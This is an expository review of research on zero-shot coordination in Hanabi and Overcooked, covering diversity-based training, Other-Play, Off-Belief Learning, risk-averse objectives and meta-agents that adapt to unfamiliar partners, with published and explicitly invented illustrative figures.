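Lupu and colleagues used the measure to train a varied group of Hanabi agents and one more agent that learned to cooperate with all of them. Copies of that agent from separate training runs averaged 24.09 points together, compared with 23.66 when the group had no reward for diversity. The gain is small because the scores were already close to the maximum of 25. It shows that encouraging policy differences can produce better training partners, but not that policy differences predict which pairs will fail.

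A different approach is to define diversity by cooperation itself. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, introduced a method called LIPO, which trains each new policy A to maximise

J(A, A) − λ J(A, B)

where J(A, A) is its self-play score, J(A, B) is its score with an existing policy B, and λ sets how much the method penalises cooperation with B. In a larger group, B is whichever other policy A cooperates with best. The best way to satisfy this objective is to find a strategy that works well but clashes with the strategies already in the group. Harmless differences like the one between P and Q earn nothing.

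Charakorn and colleagues justify the method by proving that incompatible policies cannot be similar. Yuan and colleagues give a quantitative version. Under their definition of ε-similar teammates, if an agent scores 20 with one teammate and 15 with another, the teammates cannot be ε-similar for any ε below 0.25.

Neither result holds in reverse, since two very different policies may still cooperate perfectly. Near-identical policies therefore suggest good cooperation, but a large difference does not show whether agents will cooperate well, so another predictor would be most useful in that case. Charakorn and colleagues recognise that fully compatible behaviours can differ, and use a separate part of their training objective to produce such variations.

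In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, one run of LIPO produced eight policies, which the researchers label by the dishes they prefer. Two prefer tomato and carrot salad, and another two prefer chopped lettuce. The method had trained all eight to be incompatible, so an agent's favourite dish, a natural descriptor in this game, may not predict which agents it can work with. The evidence would be stronger with scores for those pairs, because the training may not have made every pair incompatible.

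Rahman and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches more directly in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*. They trained some agents with partners chosen for differences in compatibility, and others with partners chosen for measured differences in behaviour. The first group did better with unfamiliar partners that played almost optimally.

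### Incompatibility without sabotage

Two agents that score badly together don't necessarily have different conventions, because one may be losing on purpose. An agent trained to score badly with others can learn to recognise when its partner isn't a copy of itself and then throw the game. Cui and colleagues showed this in Hanabi using a simplified version of LIPO. They trained new agents to score badly with four existing ones: Rank Bot, which prefers rank hints; Color Bot, which prefers colour hints; Clone Bot, which imitates human players; and OBL, which learns to rely on what hints literally reveal rather than on arbitrary codes. The new agents scored about 23.9 in self-play and almost zero with the agent they had trained against. In those low-scoring games, they played between 1.1 and 2.4 cards per game that they had enough information to identify as unplayable.

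Their own method, ADVERSITY, prevents this by changing the imaginary partner from turn to turn during training. With some probability, the method treats the partner as the existing agent, interprets all earlier moves as if that agent had made them, and reverses the reward. Otherwise the partner is a copy of the agent in training. The agent can't tell which partner it has, so it can't learn to sabotage only one of them and has to find conventions that the existing agent would misread. The resulting agents scored about 24 in self-play. Per game, they played at most 0.1 cards that they knew to be unplayable, about the rate at which ordinary agents do so by mistake.

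The table shows how one agent of each type scored with the four originals, averaged over both orders of play:

| Trained to clash with | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot | OBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rank Bot** | 2.2 | 19.8 | 9.9 | 20.5 |
| **Color Bot** | 9.4 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| **Clone Bot** | 6.0 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| **OBL** | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The agent in the top row uses colour hints to point out playable cards. It scores about 20 with Color Bot and only 2 with Rank Bot. Shared conventions explain this result well. Skill doesn't, because both partners score above 24 with copies of themselves. Communicativeness may not explain it either, since that descriptor doesn't distinguish colour hints from rank hints.

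Sabotage also affects which positions to use when measuring action agreement. A saboteur plays normally with a copy of itself, so its self-play descriptors and its choices in self-play positions would not show how it plays with a stranger. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) avoids such agents another way, by requiring every policy to be the best response to some possible partner. Anyone assembling a test pool should at least count the cards that each agent knowingly misplays with strangers and leave out the saboteurs.

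### A direct comparison

No published study appears to have compared how well descriptors and policy similarity predict the same pairs' scores. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) came close in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. They collected a varied pool of Hanabi agents, had every pair play, and measured behaviour such as how often each agent played a card it knew to be playable. But they used these measures to predict people's opinions of the agents and did not include policy similarity. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports both behavioural features and cross-play scores for the same agents in a task with shared controls, so its data might also suit the comparison.

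A good pool would contain agents that are about equally skilled but vary widely in how well they cooperate. Cui and colleagues released their agents, and their experiment used 12 new agents and 4 originals, which would make 120 mixed pairs. Programs written by language models could enlarge the pool, but Chirra and colleagues instructed the models to avoid private conventions that work only when both players use the same policy, so those programs alone might produce too few failures to predict.

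The tester would fit four models and compare their average errors on agents that were not in the training data. The errors below are invented, in points per game:

| Predictors | Descriptors only reflect similarity | Descriptors add information |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play scores | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Self-play scores and descriptors | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Self-play scores and agreement | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| All three | 4.0 | 3.2 |

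In both columns, descriptors improve on self-play scores alone, but this does not establish that they add anything to policy similarity. The last two rows show whether descriptors still reduce the error once the model includes agreement between the policies. The tester should also compare the full model with the one that lacks agreement, to see whether agreement improves on descriptors. For a fair comparison, the descriptor model should use both agents' coordinates, and the agreement model should allow for a curved relationship with the score.

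Descriptors could seem more useful than they are if the tester measures policy similarity poorly. Agreement in unsuitable positions is an inaccurate guide to how similar the policies are in actual play. Descriptors could then improve the prediction merely by providing a second rough estimate of the same similarity. Repeating the analysis with positions from different sources would show whether the apparent benefit remains.

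The average score also does not show how often a pair fails completely. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* found that pairs of agents trained on human games tended either to coordinate very well or to fail completely. An average of 12 points could come from a pair that always scores about 12, or from one that scores 24 in half its games and zero in the rest. The tester could separately predict the share of games that end on a third lost life and the average score in the other games.

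Matched pairs would make the result easier to understand. The tester would choose pairs with similar self-play scores and about 60 per cent agreement, some close together on the descriptor grid and others far apart. If the close pairs score higher, descriptors must contain information that agreement does not. If every position has a token available, the earlier inequality allows two agents with 60 per cent agreement to differ in communicativeness by up to 0.40, or eight intervals. At 95 per cent, they can differ by only one interval, which leaves almost nothing to compare.

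Finally, the tester can create pairs like M and N. Swapping two colours everywhere in an agent's inputs and actions produces a twin with the same descriptors and the same self-play score. An agent that treats all colours alike will play as well with its twin as with an exact copy. If an agent scores lower with its twin, the points it loses directly measure failures that these descriptors cannot predict.

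## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

A neural network has no human-written rules to draw on, so it may not match the good results of corresponding agents in the rule-based pools. It starts from random weights, and training strengthens whatever earns points with the training partner, including codes that no other player would guess.

### Rainbow and its training partners

Rainbow estimates how many points will follow each legal action and takes the action with the highest estimate. In self-play training, it learns these estimates from games with a copy of itself, so they can be badly wrong for a partner that responds differently. This is probably why the five self-play Rainbow agents that Canaan and colleagues trained did so badly with seven simple rule-based agents.

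The researchers then trained new Rainbow agents with either one rule-based partner or a mix of them. These agents did badly in self-play, partly because training with a rule-based agent b favours the policy π with the highest J(π, b), regardless of its self-play score J(π, π). If b gives hints at every opportunity but rarely plays a card, a learner would do best by playing cards and leaving the hints to b. Two copies of that learner would then both wait for hints, much like the quiet, cautious agents in the 2019 grid. Training with a mix of partners discourages such narrow habits, but the learner still hasn't trained with a copy of itself.

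This also makes descriptors harder to measure. An agent trained with b has never played with a copy of itself, and its self-play games may end early because the two copies keep misreading each other. Its communicativeness measured in self-play would then describe those failed games rather than the agent's behaviour with b. A study of such agents should report their descriptors separately for play with the training partner, with a copy and with a fixed set of other partners.

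In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) applied behavioural measures, including communicativeness and IPP, to Rainbow agents trained with rule-based partners. Most of the agents learned to play well only with partners they had met in training. Training with one particular rule-based agent, however, led Rainbow to a much more general policy. So the choice of training partner can matter as well as the number of partners.

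Perhaps that partner's behaviour gave Rainbow little opportunity to develop private codes, so it had to rely on the literal content of hints. The run may also have been lucky. Retraining with the same partner several times would help distinguish these explanations. The finding is also not evidence that descriptors predict cooperation, because if an agent does about equally well with everyone, there is little variation in its results for its partners' descriptors to predict.

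### Repeating a training run

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights, the deals and the exploratory moves. To find out whether a descriptor is repeatable for a neural method, a researcher retrains with new seeds, without steering the agents towards any descriptor value. The researcher then records every agent with the same partners and deals, and compares the spread between seeds with the spread between methods:

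R = B / (B + W)

W is the average variance between seeds of the same method, and B is the variance between the methods' true averages. R is near 1 if the method largely determines the descriptor and near 0 if the seed does.

Suppose a researcher trains four seeds with each of three methods and gets these invented values:

| Method | Communicativeness of each seed | Mean | IPP of each seed | Mean |
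|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.42, 0.44, 0.46, 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Cautious partner | 0.52, 0.54, 0.56, 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.55, 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Talkative partner | 0.62, 0.64, 0.66, 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.80 |

For both descriptors, the method means are 0.10 apart, so their variance is 0.01. Some of that variance comes from random differences between seeds. Each mean is an average over four seeds, so subtracting W/4 removes that part.

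For communicativeness, W is 0.00067, so B is 0.01 − 0.00017 = 0.00983 and R is 0.00983/0.0105 = 0.94. For IPP, W is 0.0167, so B is 0.01 − 0.0042 = 0.0058 and R is 0.0058/0.0225 = 0.26. Someone who knew only the training method could predict a new agent's communicativeness fairly well but would have to measure its IPP.

A descriptor with a low R may still be useful for predicting cooperation. IPP could still show which partner suits each agent if researchers measure it for every agent instead of assuming that agents trained the same way are alike.

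R also depends on which methods the researcher compares. Adding a method that produces agents that almost never hint would raise R for communicativeness, even if the original methods' agents varied as much between seeds as before. If the methods hardly differ, R can be low even for a very stable descriptor. For example, the actor-critic and Rainbow agents in *The Hanabi Challenge* all hint at almost the same rate, so the rate is stable between seeds but doesn't distinguish the methods. A report should therefore give the standard deviation between seeds as well as R.

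Those hint rates are also the closest thing to published evidence on this question. There appear to be no published values of communicativeness or IPP for repeated training runs of one method, so nobody can yet calculate a real R for either descriptor. The hint rates cover only two actor-critic agents and three Rainbow agents, far too few to estimate R, and they measure hints as a share of all turns, which is not the same as communicativeness.

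Some of W is measurement error. With 100 games per agent, the rough standard error of communicativeness given earlier is 0.009, which would account for about 12 per cent of the seed variance in the example. A researcher can estimate this part by resampling whole games and then subtract it.

Four seeds would give only a rough estimate of the spread. If seed values follow a normal distribution, the 95 per cent confidence interval for one method's standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. With eight seeds it runs from about 0.7 to 2.0 times.

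Rare failures are even easier to miss. One of the 11 Rainbow agents that Jeon and Kim trained failed when paired with each of the others. If one seed in 11 generally produces such an agent, a researcher who trains four seeds has a 68 per cent chance of not seeing one, and a researcher who trains eight has a 47 per cent chance.

Seeds can also fall into separate groups. If half the seeds of a method have a communicativeness of 0.3 and half have 0.6, the mean of 0.45 describes none of them. Wolski and colleagues found such groups in the cross-play scores of agents trained for Yokai, another cooperative game. They trained eight seeds for each version of the training program, and in one version three of the eight were noticeably weaker than the rest.

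If three of eight seeds are weak, 18 of the 28 possible pairs include at least one of them. A researcher who counted those pairs as 18 independent failures would be far too confident that the method was bad. When Wolski and colleagues estimated their standard errors, they let each seed take part in only one pairing with another seed from the same version, which prevents a weak seed from counting as several separate pieces of evidence.

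### Other-Play

Some training methods try to make independent seeds compatible from the start. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) introduced one that discourages codes based on arbitrary labels. Because Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, Other-Play can train an agent with a copy of itself that sees the colours under random new labels. It looks for the policy with the highest average score over all relabellings φ:

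average over φ of J(π, φ(π))

Agents M and N from the comparison of policies use opposite colour codes, so if the training swaps red and blue for M's copy, the copy behaves exactly like N. If this happens in half the games, M's code earns one point in each unswapped game and nothing in the others, an average of 0.5 before the penalty for lost lives. A plainer strategy that earned 0.6 whatever the colours were called would score lower than the code in ordinary self-play but higher in Other-Play.

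The improvement in Hanabi is large. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) gives two-player scores for one set of agents trained without Other-Play and another trained with it:

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Without Other-Play | 23.97 | 6.26 |
| With Other-Play | 23.1 | 16.88 |

The agents trained with Other-Play score about 6 points lower when they play with one another than when they play with copies of themselves, while the other agents score nearly 18 points lower.

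Other-Play achieves this without setting targets for communicativeness, risk aversion or IPP. M and N show that matching those descriptors would not have been enough. Other-Play addresses the kind of failure seen in M and N, so the descriptors may have a better chance of predicting the differences that remain between its agents.

Other-Play still permits some arbitrary conventions. It never relabels card ranks, which are not interchangeable because a 1 must be played before a 2. One training run could therefore settle on "a hint about 5s means discard your oldest card" while another gives the same hint a different meaning. Someone must also supply the list of symmetries, which is easy for Hanabi's colours, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding the symmetries of a new task is computationally hard. They instead trained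 a sequence of policies, each learning to play with the one before it, and got competitive results in Hanabi by training all the levels at the same time.

Retraining with new seeds also doesn't show whether agents would cooperate if different teams had written their training code. Wolski and colleagues tested this by building 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, with different network designs and training settings. They discarded 11 versions that scored below 5 in self-play. Agents from the remaining 11 averaged 4.89 when paired with other seeds of the same version and 4.85 when paired with agents from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error. Compatibility therefore did not depend on sharing a network design or training settings, at least among competent agents in this game. A study of whether descriptors are repeatable could vary training in the same way, since a descriptor's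 value might stay the same with a new seed but change with the network or the settings.

### Off-Belief Learning

Other-Play restricts the labels that a code can use. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) goes further and fixes how the agent interprets its partner's past actions. The method starts from a given policy, π₀, and trains a new one, π₁, on the assumption that every action so far came from π₀ and every action from now on will come from π₁.

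If π₀ chooses its actions at random, a partner's choice of hint carries no information beyond the hint's literal content. Most people would play the hinted 2 in the earlier example, but an agent trained by this method from a random π₀ would still put the chance that the card is playable at 4 in 10.

The same literal calculation produces the risk-aversion descriptor, so for this agent, unlike one that relies on conventions, the descriptor averages the chances of success that its policy uses.

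The assumption about the partner's future play matters just as much. An agent trained to play well with a random partner would also read hints literally, but it would learn that giving hints is pointless, because a random player ignores them. Off-Belief Learning assumes that the partner will respond sensibly from now on, so the agent learns to give useful information.

The method scores each action a by the expected number of points that will follow it, given the history h that the agent has observed and the two assumptions. The agent then chooses with these probabilities:

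π₁(a | h) = exp[Q(a | h)/T] / Σ exp[Q(a′ | h)/T]

Here Q is the expected number of points, the sum covers all legal actions a′, and T sets how much randomness remains. As T approaches zero, the agent always takes the action with the highest Q.

Hu and colleagues prove that for any T above zero, each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁. Working backwards from the end of a game shows why. On the last turn, the value of an action depends only on the rules and on beliefs that π₀ has already fixed. Once the policy for that turn is determined, the policy for the turn before it can be determined in the same way, and so on back to the first. In ordinary self-play, by contrast, the meaning of a hint depends on the policy that is still being learned, so several incompatible codes can each be self-consistent.

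In principle, independent runs therefore produce identical policies and score the same when paired with each other as in self-play. Neural networks only approximate the exact solution, so real runs differ somewhat. In Hanabi, the version that starts from random play scored 20.92 in self-play, which is a useful estimate of what a team can score without conventions.

Repeating the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀ adds conventions in a controlled way. The second-level agent treats hints as coming from a sensible first-level player, who would tend to share useful facts. Hu and colleagues prove that each repetition lowers the self-play score by at most tT/e, where t is the maximum number of turns and e is about 2.718, so the loss disappears as T approaches zero. They report much higher cross-play scores than earlier methods, especially after repetition.

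Two exact runs would also have identical descriptors, but only because their policies are identical. If a pool mixed these agents with ordinary self-play agents, descriptor distance could therefore seem to predict cooperation when it was only separating near-copies from other agents.

### Strategic risk aversion

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, train agents to be cautious about their partners. Ordinary training maximises the average score with the expected partner. Their objective also lowers the value of any policy whose score would fall sharply if the partner behaved somewhat differently:

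value of π = minimum over p of [ J(π, p) + (1/τ) KL(p, q) ]

Here q is the partner's current policy and p is an altered version of it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far p is from q. The minimum finds the most damaging alteration, allowing for a penalty that grows with this divergence. The setting τ controls how cautious the agent is. When τ is close to zero, the penalty for any alteration is so large that the objective reduces to the ordinary average. A large τ makes the agent prepare for almost the worst possible partner.

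Suppose a partner acts as expected 90 per cent of the time, and an agent can choose between two strategies. With τ = 0.5, these invented scores give the following values:

| Strategy | Partner acts as expected | Partner deviates | Average score | Value with τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elaborate code | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Plain play | 8 | 7 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Ordinary training favours the code, while the cautious objective favours plain play. When agents use the code, the most damaging alteration raises the chance of a deviation from 10 to 94 per cent. When they use plain play, it raises the chance to only about 15 per cent, and a deviation does little harm.

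Finding the worst alteration exactly would be too slow for a neural network. Qu and colleagues therefore train a second network, the adversary, to take the partner's place and lower the agent's score while staying close to the real partner's policy. With the same number of training steps, this takes roughly twice as long as ordinary training.

Strategic risk aversion, which the researcher builds in through τ, concerns what a partner might do. It differs from the Hanabi descriptor called risk aversion, which summarises the cards an agent has played.

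The two can even rank agents in opposite orders. An agent that plays only fully identified cards has a descriptor value of 1, but it depends heavily on its partner to identify them, so a quiet partner can leave it with nothing to play. An agent that will play a card with a 60 per cent chance of success has a lower value and copes better with a partner that hints less than expected. Qu and colleagues compare scores, not card-play descriptors, so it is unclear whether their training raises or lowers the descriptor value in Hanabi.

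For their Hanabi test, the researchers used a small version of the game with three colours and three ranks, in which a perfect score is 9. They trained 10 ordinary agents and 10 strategically risk-averse agents from different seeds and played every combination, giving a 20 by 20 matrix. Each entry is an average over 50 games. Leaving aside seat order, the matrix covers 45 pairs of different ordinary agents, 45 pairs of different risk-averse agents and 100 mixed pairs. They did this for both two-player and four-player games.

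The ordinary agents' scores fell drastically when the agents played with unfamiliar partners instead of their training partners, and varied more from pair to pair. The risk-averse agents' scores fell less. Qu and colleagues show the matrix of scores as a coloured grid without listing the numbers, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size.

The reason the method helps in Hanabi is unclear. The adversary had very little freedom because τ was only 0.01, compared with 10 in the researchers' Overcooked experiments. Suppose a partner follows a two-way colour code 99 per cent of the time. Reversing the code would have a divergence of about 4.5 for each hint, which the formula multiplies by 100, so the adversary would incur a penalty of about 450 to remove at most 9 points. Actual training rescales the scores, so these numbers are only illustrative, but training seems to have prepared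 the agents for occasional slips by a familiar partner rather than for a stranger with the opposite code. Tolerance of small slips may still make a policy less dependent on precise signals, which would also help with strangers.

The Overcooked experiment shows a different kind of failure, which a descriptor might predict well. In the researchers' simplified kitchen, both agents earn 1 point when either picks up an onion and 10 when either puts one in the pot, but each loses 0.2 when it moves. In all 30 ordinary training runs, one agent learned to stay still while its teammate did the work. Two idle agents from different runs failed when paired because neither fetched onions. In strategically risk-averse pairs, both agents contributed, and they did about as well with new partners as with their training partners.

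The share of turns on which an agent moves would probably separate the idle agents from the working ones. A predictor that used both agents' values, not just the distance between them, could then learn that an idle agent needs a working partner to succeed.

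## Choosing a strategy for an unfamiliar partner

At the end of their 2019 paper, Canaan and colleagues suggested a Hanabi agent that identifies its partner's style and picks a suitable response from a set of ready-made strategies. They built it in 2020 and called it a meta-agent because it only chooses which existing agent's action to copy on each turn. It did well when given the partner's niche but badly when it had to estimate the niche.

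### The response table

The meta-agent's preparation uses one of the three pools of rule-based agents from the 2020 search:

1. Every pair of agents in the pool plays 400 games. (The paper's methods section gives 300.)
2. The agent with the highest average over all partners becomes the generalist.
3. For each niche, the agent that scored highest with that niche's elite becomes the specialist. The full list of niches and specialists is the response table.

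During play, the meta-agent estimates its partner's niche by counting the partner's hints, the turns on which the partner had a token available, and the known attributes of each card the partner plays. It takes the generalist's action until it has seen a set number of turns. After that, it takes the action of the specialist for the estimated niche. The pseudocode printed in the paper reverses these two branches and uses the generalist when confidence is high, so anyone rebuilding the system should follow the description here instead.

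The counts carry over from one game to the next. The meta-agent can learn about a partner over many games because it recognises repeat partners by an anonymous label.

The three generalists have an IPP of at least 0.80 and a communicativeness between 0.40 and 0.50. The best agents in self-play have a lower IPP and hint a little more. An agent that waits for more literal information probably depends less on how its partner chooses hints, which would make it a safer choice with unfamiliar partners.

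### Three versions, three pools

Canaan and colleagues compared three versions of the meta-agent. The "oracle" receives the partner's true niche from the experimenters and always uses the specialist listed for that niche in the table. The "generalist" never switches. The "adaptive" version estimates the niche and follows the table from its first turn. The researchers also tried delaying the switch by various numbers of turns, but the score after the switch hardly changed.

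They prepared each version separately with each pool, then had it play 1,000 games with every agent in all three pools. The right-hand column below averages the six combinations in which the partners came from a pool that the meta-agent had not trained on:

| Version | Partners from its own pool | Partners from the other pools |
|---|---|---|
| Told the true niche | 12.99 | 12.59 |
| One fixed generalist | 12.25 | 11.93 |
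| Estimating the niche | 10.37 | 10.34 |

The generalist has the highest average score of any single agent in its own pool, apart from errors due to luck in the training games. Choosing specialists without regard to the partner could not beat it, so the oracle's gain of 0.73 points comes from matching the response to the partner rather than from using stronger agents overall.

That gain alone is weak evidence about descriptors, because the table was built from games with those same partners, and a table that listed them by name would have worked equally well. With the other two pools, the oracle is given only a new agent's niche and responds as it would to a different agent from that niche. It still beats the generalist by 0.66 points, about 90 per cent of the original gain, and scores higher in all six combinations. This is among the strongest evidence that niches carry information about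 new agents. High scores between corresponding agents could merely reflect equal skill, but here the niche helps identify which partner suits an agent better.

The size of the benefit is less certain. It averages about 0.3 points for the table from run 1, 0.8 for run 2 and 0.9 for run 3. These averages differ partly because the generalist from run 1 did better with new pools than the other two generalists. Compared with that generalist, the tables from the other runs gain only 0.3 to 0.5 points in pools 2 and 3. Each score covers about 310,000 games, so luck in the deal can't explain differences this large, but three runs are too few to establish how large the benefit usually is.

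All three pools also use the same rule library, so a specialist's hints are broadly familiar to every partner. If the pools had included agents like M and N, which have the same descriptors but opposite colour codes, the table could have listed only one response for both.

The paper does not show which niches benefit. Much of the gain may come from the reckless agents that do best with a partner who hints constantly, in which case someone with a competent partner might gain very little. A useful control would be a meta-agent that receives the partner's self-play score instead of its niche. If that version gained as much, the table's benefit would come mainly from distinguishing weak partners from strong ones.

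### Why the estimates were wrong

The adaptive version scored almost two points less than the generalist even in its own pool, where the table was right for every partner. The researchers therefore checked the niche estimates made by the version trained on run 1. Across its 311 partners, the mean absolute error was 0.11 (about two intervals) for communicativeness and 0.27 (about five intervals) for IPP.

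More data would not have helped. The estimates used all 1,000 games with each partner, which should bring the sampling error for communicativeness well below 0.01. The errors were also mostly underestimates, which make up more than four-fifths of the total error on each scale. On average, the meta-agent underestimated communicativeness by 0.07 and IPP by 0.20.

Canaan and colleagues think the cause is that the table uses descriptors from self-play, while the meta-agent observes its partner in a different pairing. For example, suppose agent T plays a card whenever its literal chance of success is at least 60 per cent. At the start of a game, its partner wants it to play a red 1 and can give the two useful hints in either order:

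- If the partner names the colour first, T knows only that the card is red. The chance is 30 per cent, so T waits. When the partner also names the rank, T plays the card knowing both attributes.
- If the partner names the rank first, T knows that the card is a 1. Every 1 is playable at this point, so T plays it immediately, knowing one attribute.

A play counts as 1 towards T's IPP if T's partner named the card's colour first, and 0.5 otherwise. If copies of T name the colour first for six cards in ten, T's self-play IPP is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.5)/10, or 0.80. If the meta-agent names the colour first for only two cards in ten, it observes an IPP of (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/10, or 0.60, and looks up a niche four intervals away.

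T's communicativeness can shift too. With faster hints, T more often knows of a card it can play, and if its rules put playing before hinting, it will hint less. Suppose T hints on 10 of 20 turns when paired with a copy of itself. If it plays a card on three of those turns instead, its communicativeness falls from 0.50 to 0.35.

Errors like these can lead the meta-agent to choose a very unsuitable specialist. A partner whose true IPP is 0.70 may be estimated at 0.50, where the table often lists agents that hint at almost every opportunity. Switching to one of those agents changes the hints the partner receives, which can change the partner's behaviour again. The estimate then mixes games played with different specialists and may never settle on the right niche.

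### Making the measurements comparable

The simplest remedy is to measure the agents in the table under the same conditions as the new partner. Researchers could record every agent in the pool playing with the generalist, then have the meta-agent play as the generalist while it measures the new partner. At 100 games per agent, this would add about 31,000 games to the roughly 19 million needed for the table. The meta-agent would have to stop updating its estimate once it switched to a specialist, or keep separate counts for each specialist.

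A standard panel of several partners would give more information, because each agent would have a pair of descriptors for each panel member. Some of the tools already exist. The software project *hanabi ad hoc learning* records communicativeness and IPP for Rainbow agents paired with named rule-based agents. *JaxAHT* (2026), a library for research on cooperation with strangers, includes a fixed set of rule-based and trained Hanabi partners, which is meant for scoring new agents but could also serve as a panel. The observer must be able to play the panel's strategies with the stranger, so a panel wouldn't help someone who has only records of the stranger's past games with others.

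Canaan and colleagues suggest that the meta-agent could also "triangulate" by trying several strategies and watching how the partner responds. Compare T with agent U, which waits until it knows both attributes. These are their IPP values when the partner always gives the two hints about a playable 1 in the same order:

| Agent | Colour first | Rank first |
|---|---|---|
| **T**, plays at 60 per cent | 1.0 | 0.5 |
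| **U**, waits for both attributes | 1.0 | 1.0 |

An observer who always names the colour first can't tell the two agents apart, but changing the order reveals the difference. However, some of the strategies used for probing will suit the partner badly. If probing loses two points a game for five games and the right specialist then gains 0.7 points a game, the meta-agent needs about 14 more games to make up the loss.

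Descriptors that depend less on the partner would partly avoid this problem. Communicativeness had a much smaller error than IPP, so it may be better for identifying strangers. But a useful descriptor must also vary between agents.

A measure tied to one kind of situation should vary less from partner to partner than an average over a whole game. For example, an observer could record how often an agent plays a card when it knows only the card's rank, but that is enough to be sure the card is playable. T would always play and U never would, whichever partner they had. But this situation may come up only a few times in a short record, and a partner who always names the colour first would rarely create it.

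### Recognising a policy instead of a niche

An agent can also skip descriptors and ask which known policy best explains its partner's actions. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad Hoc Partners in Hanabi*, replaced the niche estimate with a belief about each policy in a MAP-Elites pool. After every action a, Bayes' rule updates the belief in policy π:

new belief in π = old belief in π × P(a | π) / total of the same product over all policies

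Suppose two policies seem equally likely, and the partner then gives a hint that the first would give 90 per cent of the time in that situation and the second 30 per cent. The probability of the first policy rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75 per cent. Since the percentages depend on the situation, a partner that behaves differently because it received different hints need not mislead the observer.

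Over episodes of ten games with one partner, the adaptive version of this agent beat a generalist when the training and evaluation pools were the same. This clearly improves on the 2020 version but does not show that the method transfers to new agents. At 62 per cent agreement between corresponding agents, a new agent would match its counterpart for ten turns in a row less than 1 per cent of the time if turns were independent. The observer must therefore treat an unexpected action as weak evidence against a policy rather than rule it out.

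Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022), in *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, tested partners inside and outside the known set, using seven Hanabi policies, three trained by reinforcement learning and four written by hand. Their agent has to infer its own cards as well as the partner's policy, because whether a hint makes sense for a given policy depends on those cards, which only the partner can see. It alternates between sampling likely cards given a policy and sampling a likely policy given those cards. It then plays the policy it has sampled most often, assuming that the best partner for a policy is a copy of itself.

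When the set included the partner's policy, the average over the seven partners was 18.1 points, against 7.8 without the inference. These are the averages when the set did not include it:

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Without the inference | 5.8 |
| With the inference, first game | 11.6 |
| After one earlier game | 13.5 |
| After four earlier games | 14.4 |
| Best available policy for each partner | 15.6 |

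After four games, the method was close to the best that its set of policies allowed. It selected policies by how well they explained the partner's actions, yet in most games it settled on the one with the highest cross-play score with that partner. This supports using policy similarity to predict compatibility, although seven policies are a small sample. The choice of policies in the set could seriously limit the score. With one of the reinforcement-learned partners, the score fell from 23.0 to 10.4 when the partner's policy was removed from the set, and even the best remaining policy scored 16.4.

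### Grouping partners by which responses work

A response table doesn't need a descriptor grid. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, group Overcooked partners by how well they cooperate, using this measure:

s(A, B) = [J(A, B) + J(B, A)] / [J(A, A) + J(B, B)]

The value is 1 if A and B score as well together as with copies of themselves. It is 0 for M and N, whose colour codes clash, and 1 for P and Q, which differ only in harmless discards. Descriptors and action agreement could not distinguish these two cases. Computing the value requires games between the known agents, but preparing a response table already requires those games.

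Ni and colleagues train one specialist for each group of partners. During play, a network predicts what the partner intends to do, such as fetch an onion, and the system uses the predictions to choose the closest group. In Overcooked, the system scored higher than a single agent trained with the whole pool, and the gap widened as the pool grew. The researchers think a single agent trained with many kinds of partner tends to settle on one compromise strategy instead of learning to adapt.

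### Learning a representation of the partner

The descriptors themselves can also be learned. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces a system called TALENTS, which represents a partner by eight numbers that a neural network extracts from its recent play. The researchers tested it in a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. It works as follows:

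1. An encoder network compresses 50 time steps of an agent's play into the eight numbers, and a decoder network uses them to predict the agent's next 50 actions. Training both together makes the numbers capture whatever helps to predict behaviour.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the results into types of partner. In one kitchen it found 11 types.
3. The decoder generates new partners of each type, and a cooperating agent trains with them while receiving the type as an input.
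4. With a stranger, the system predicts the partner's next action once for each type. It gives more weight to the types that predict well and plays the response to the leading type.

After each update, the system also redistributes 40 per cent of the total weight equally among the types. With 11 types, none can fall below about 3.6 per cent, so the system can adjust its weights quickly if the partner's behaviour changes. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without this step failed to detect the change and earned less in the second half.

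They compared TALENTS with GAMMA, a method that also trains with generated partners but does not sort them into types, and with a single best response to the original training pool. These are the average scores with 12 new partners when the training pool consisted of agents with varied preferences for kitchen tasks:

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 842 | 574 | 470 |
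| Hallway | 643 | 513 | 454 |
| Ring | 648 | 388 | 640 |
| Forced Coordination | 57 | 48 | 79 |

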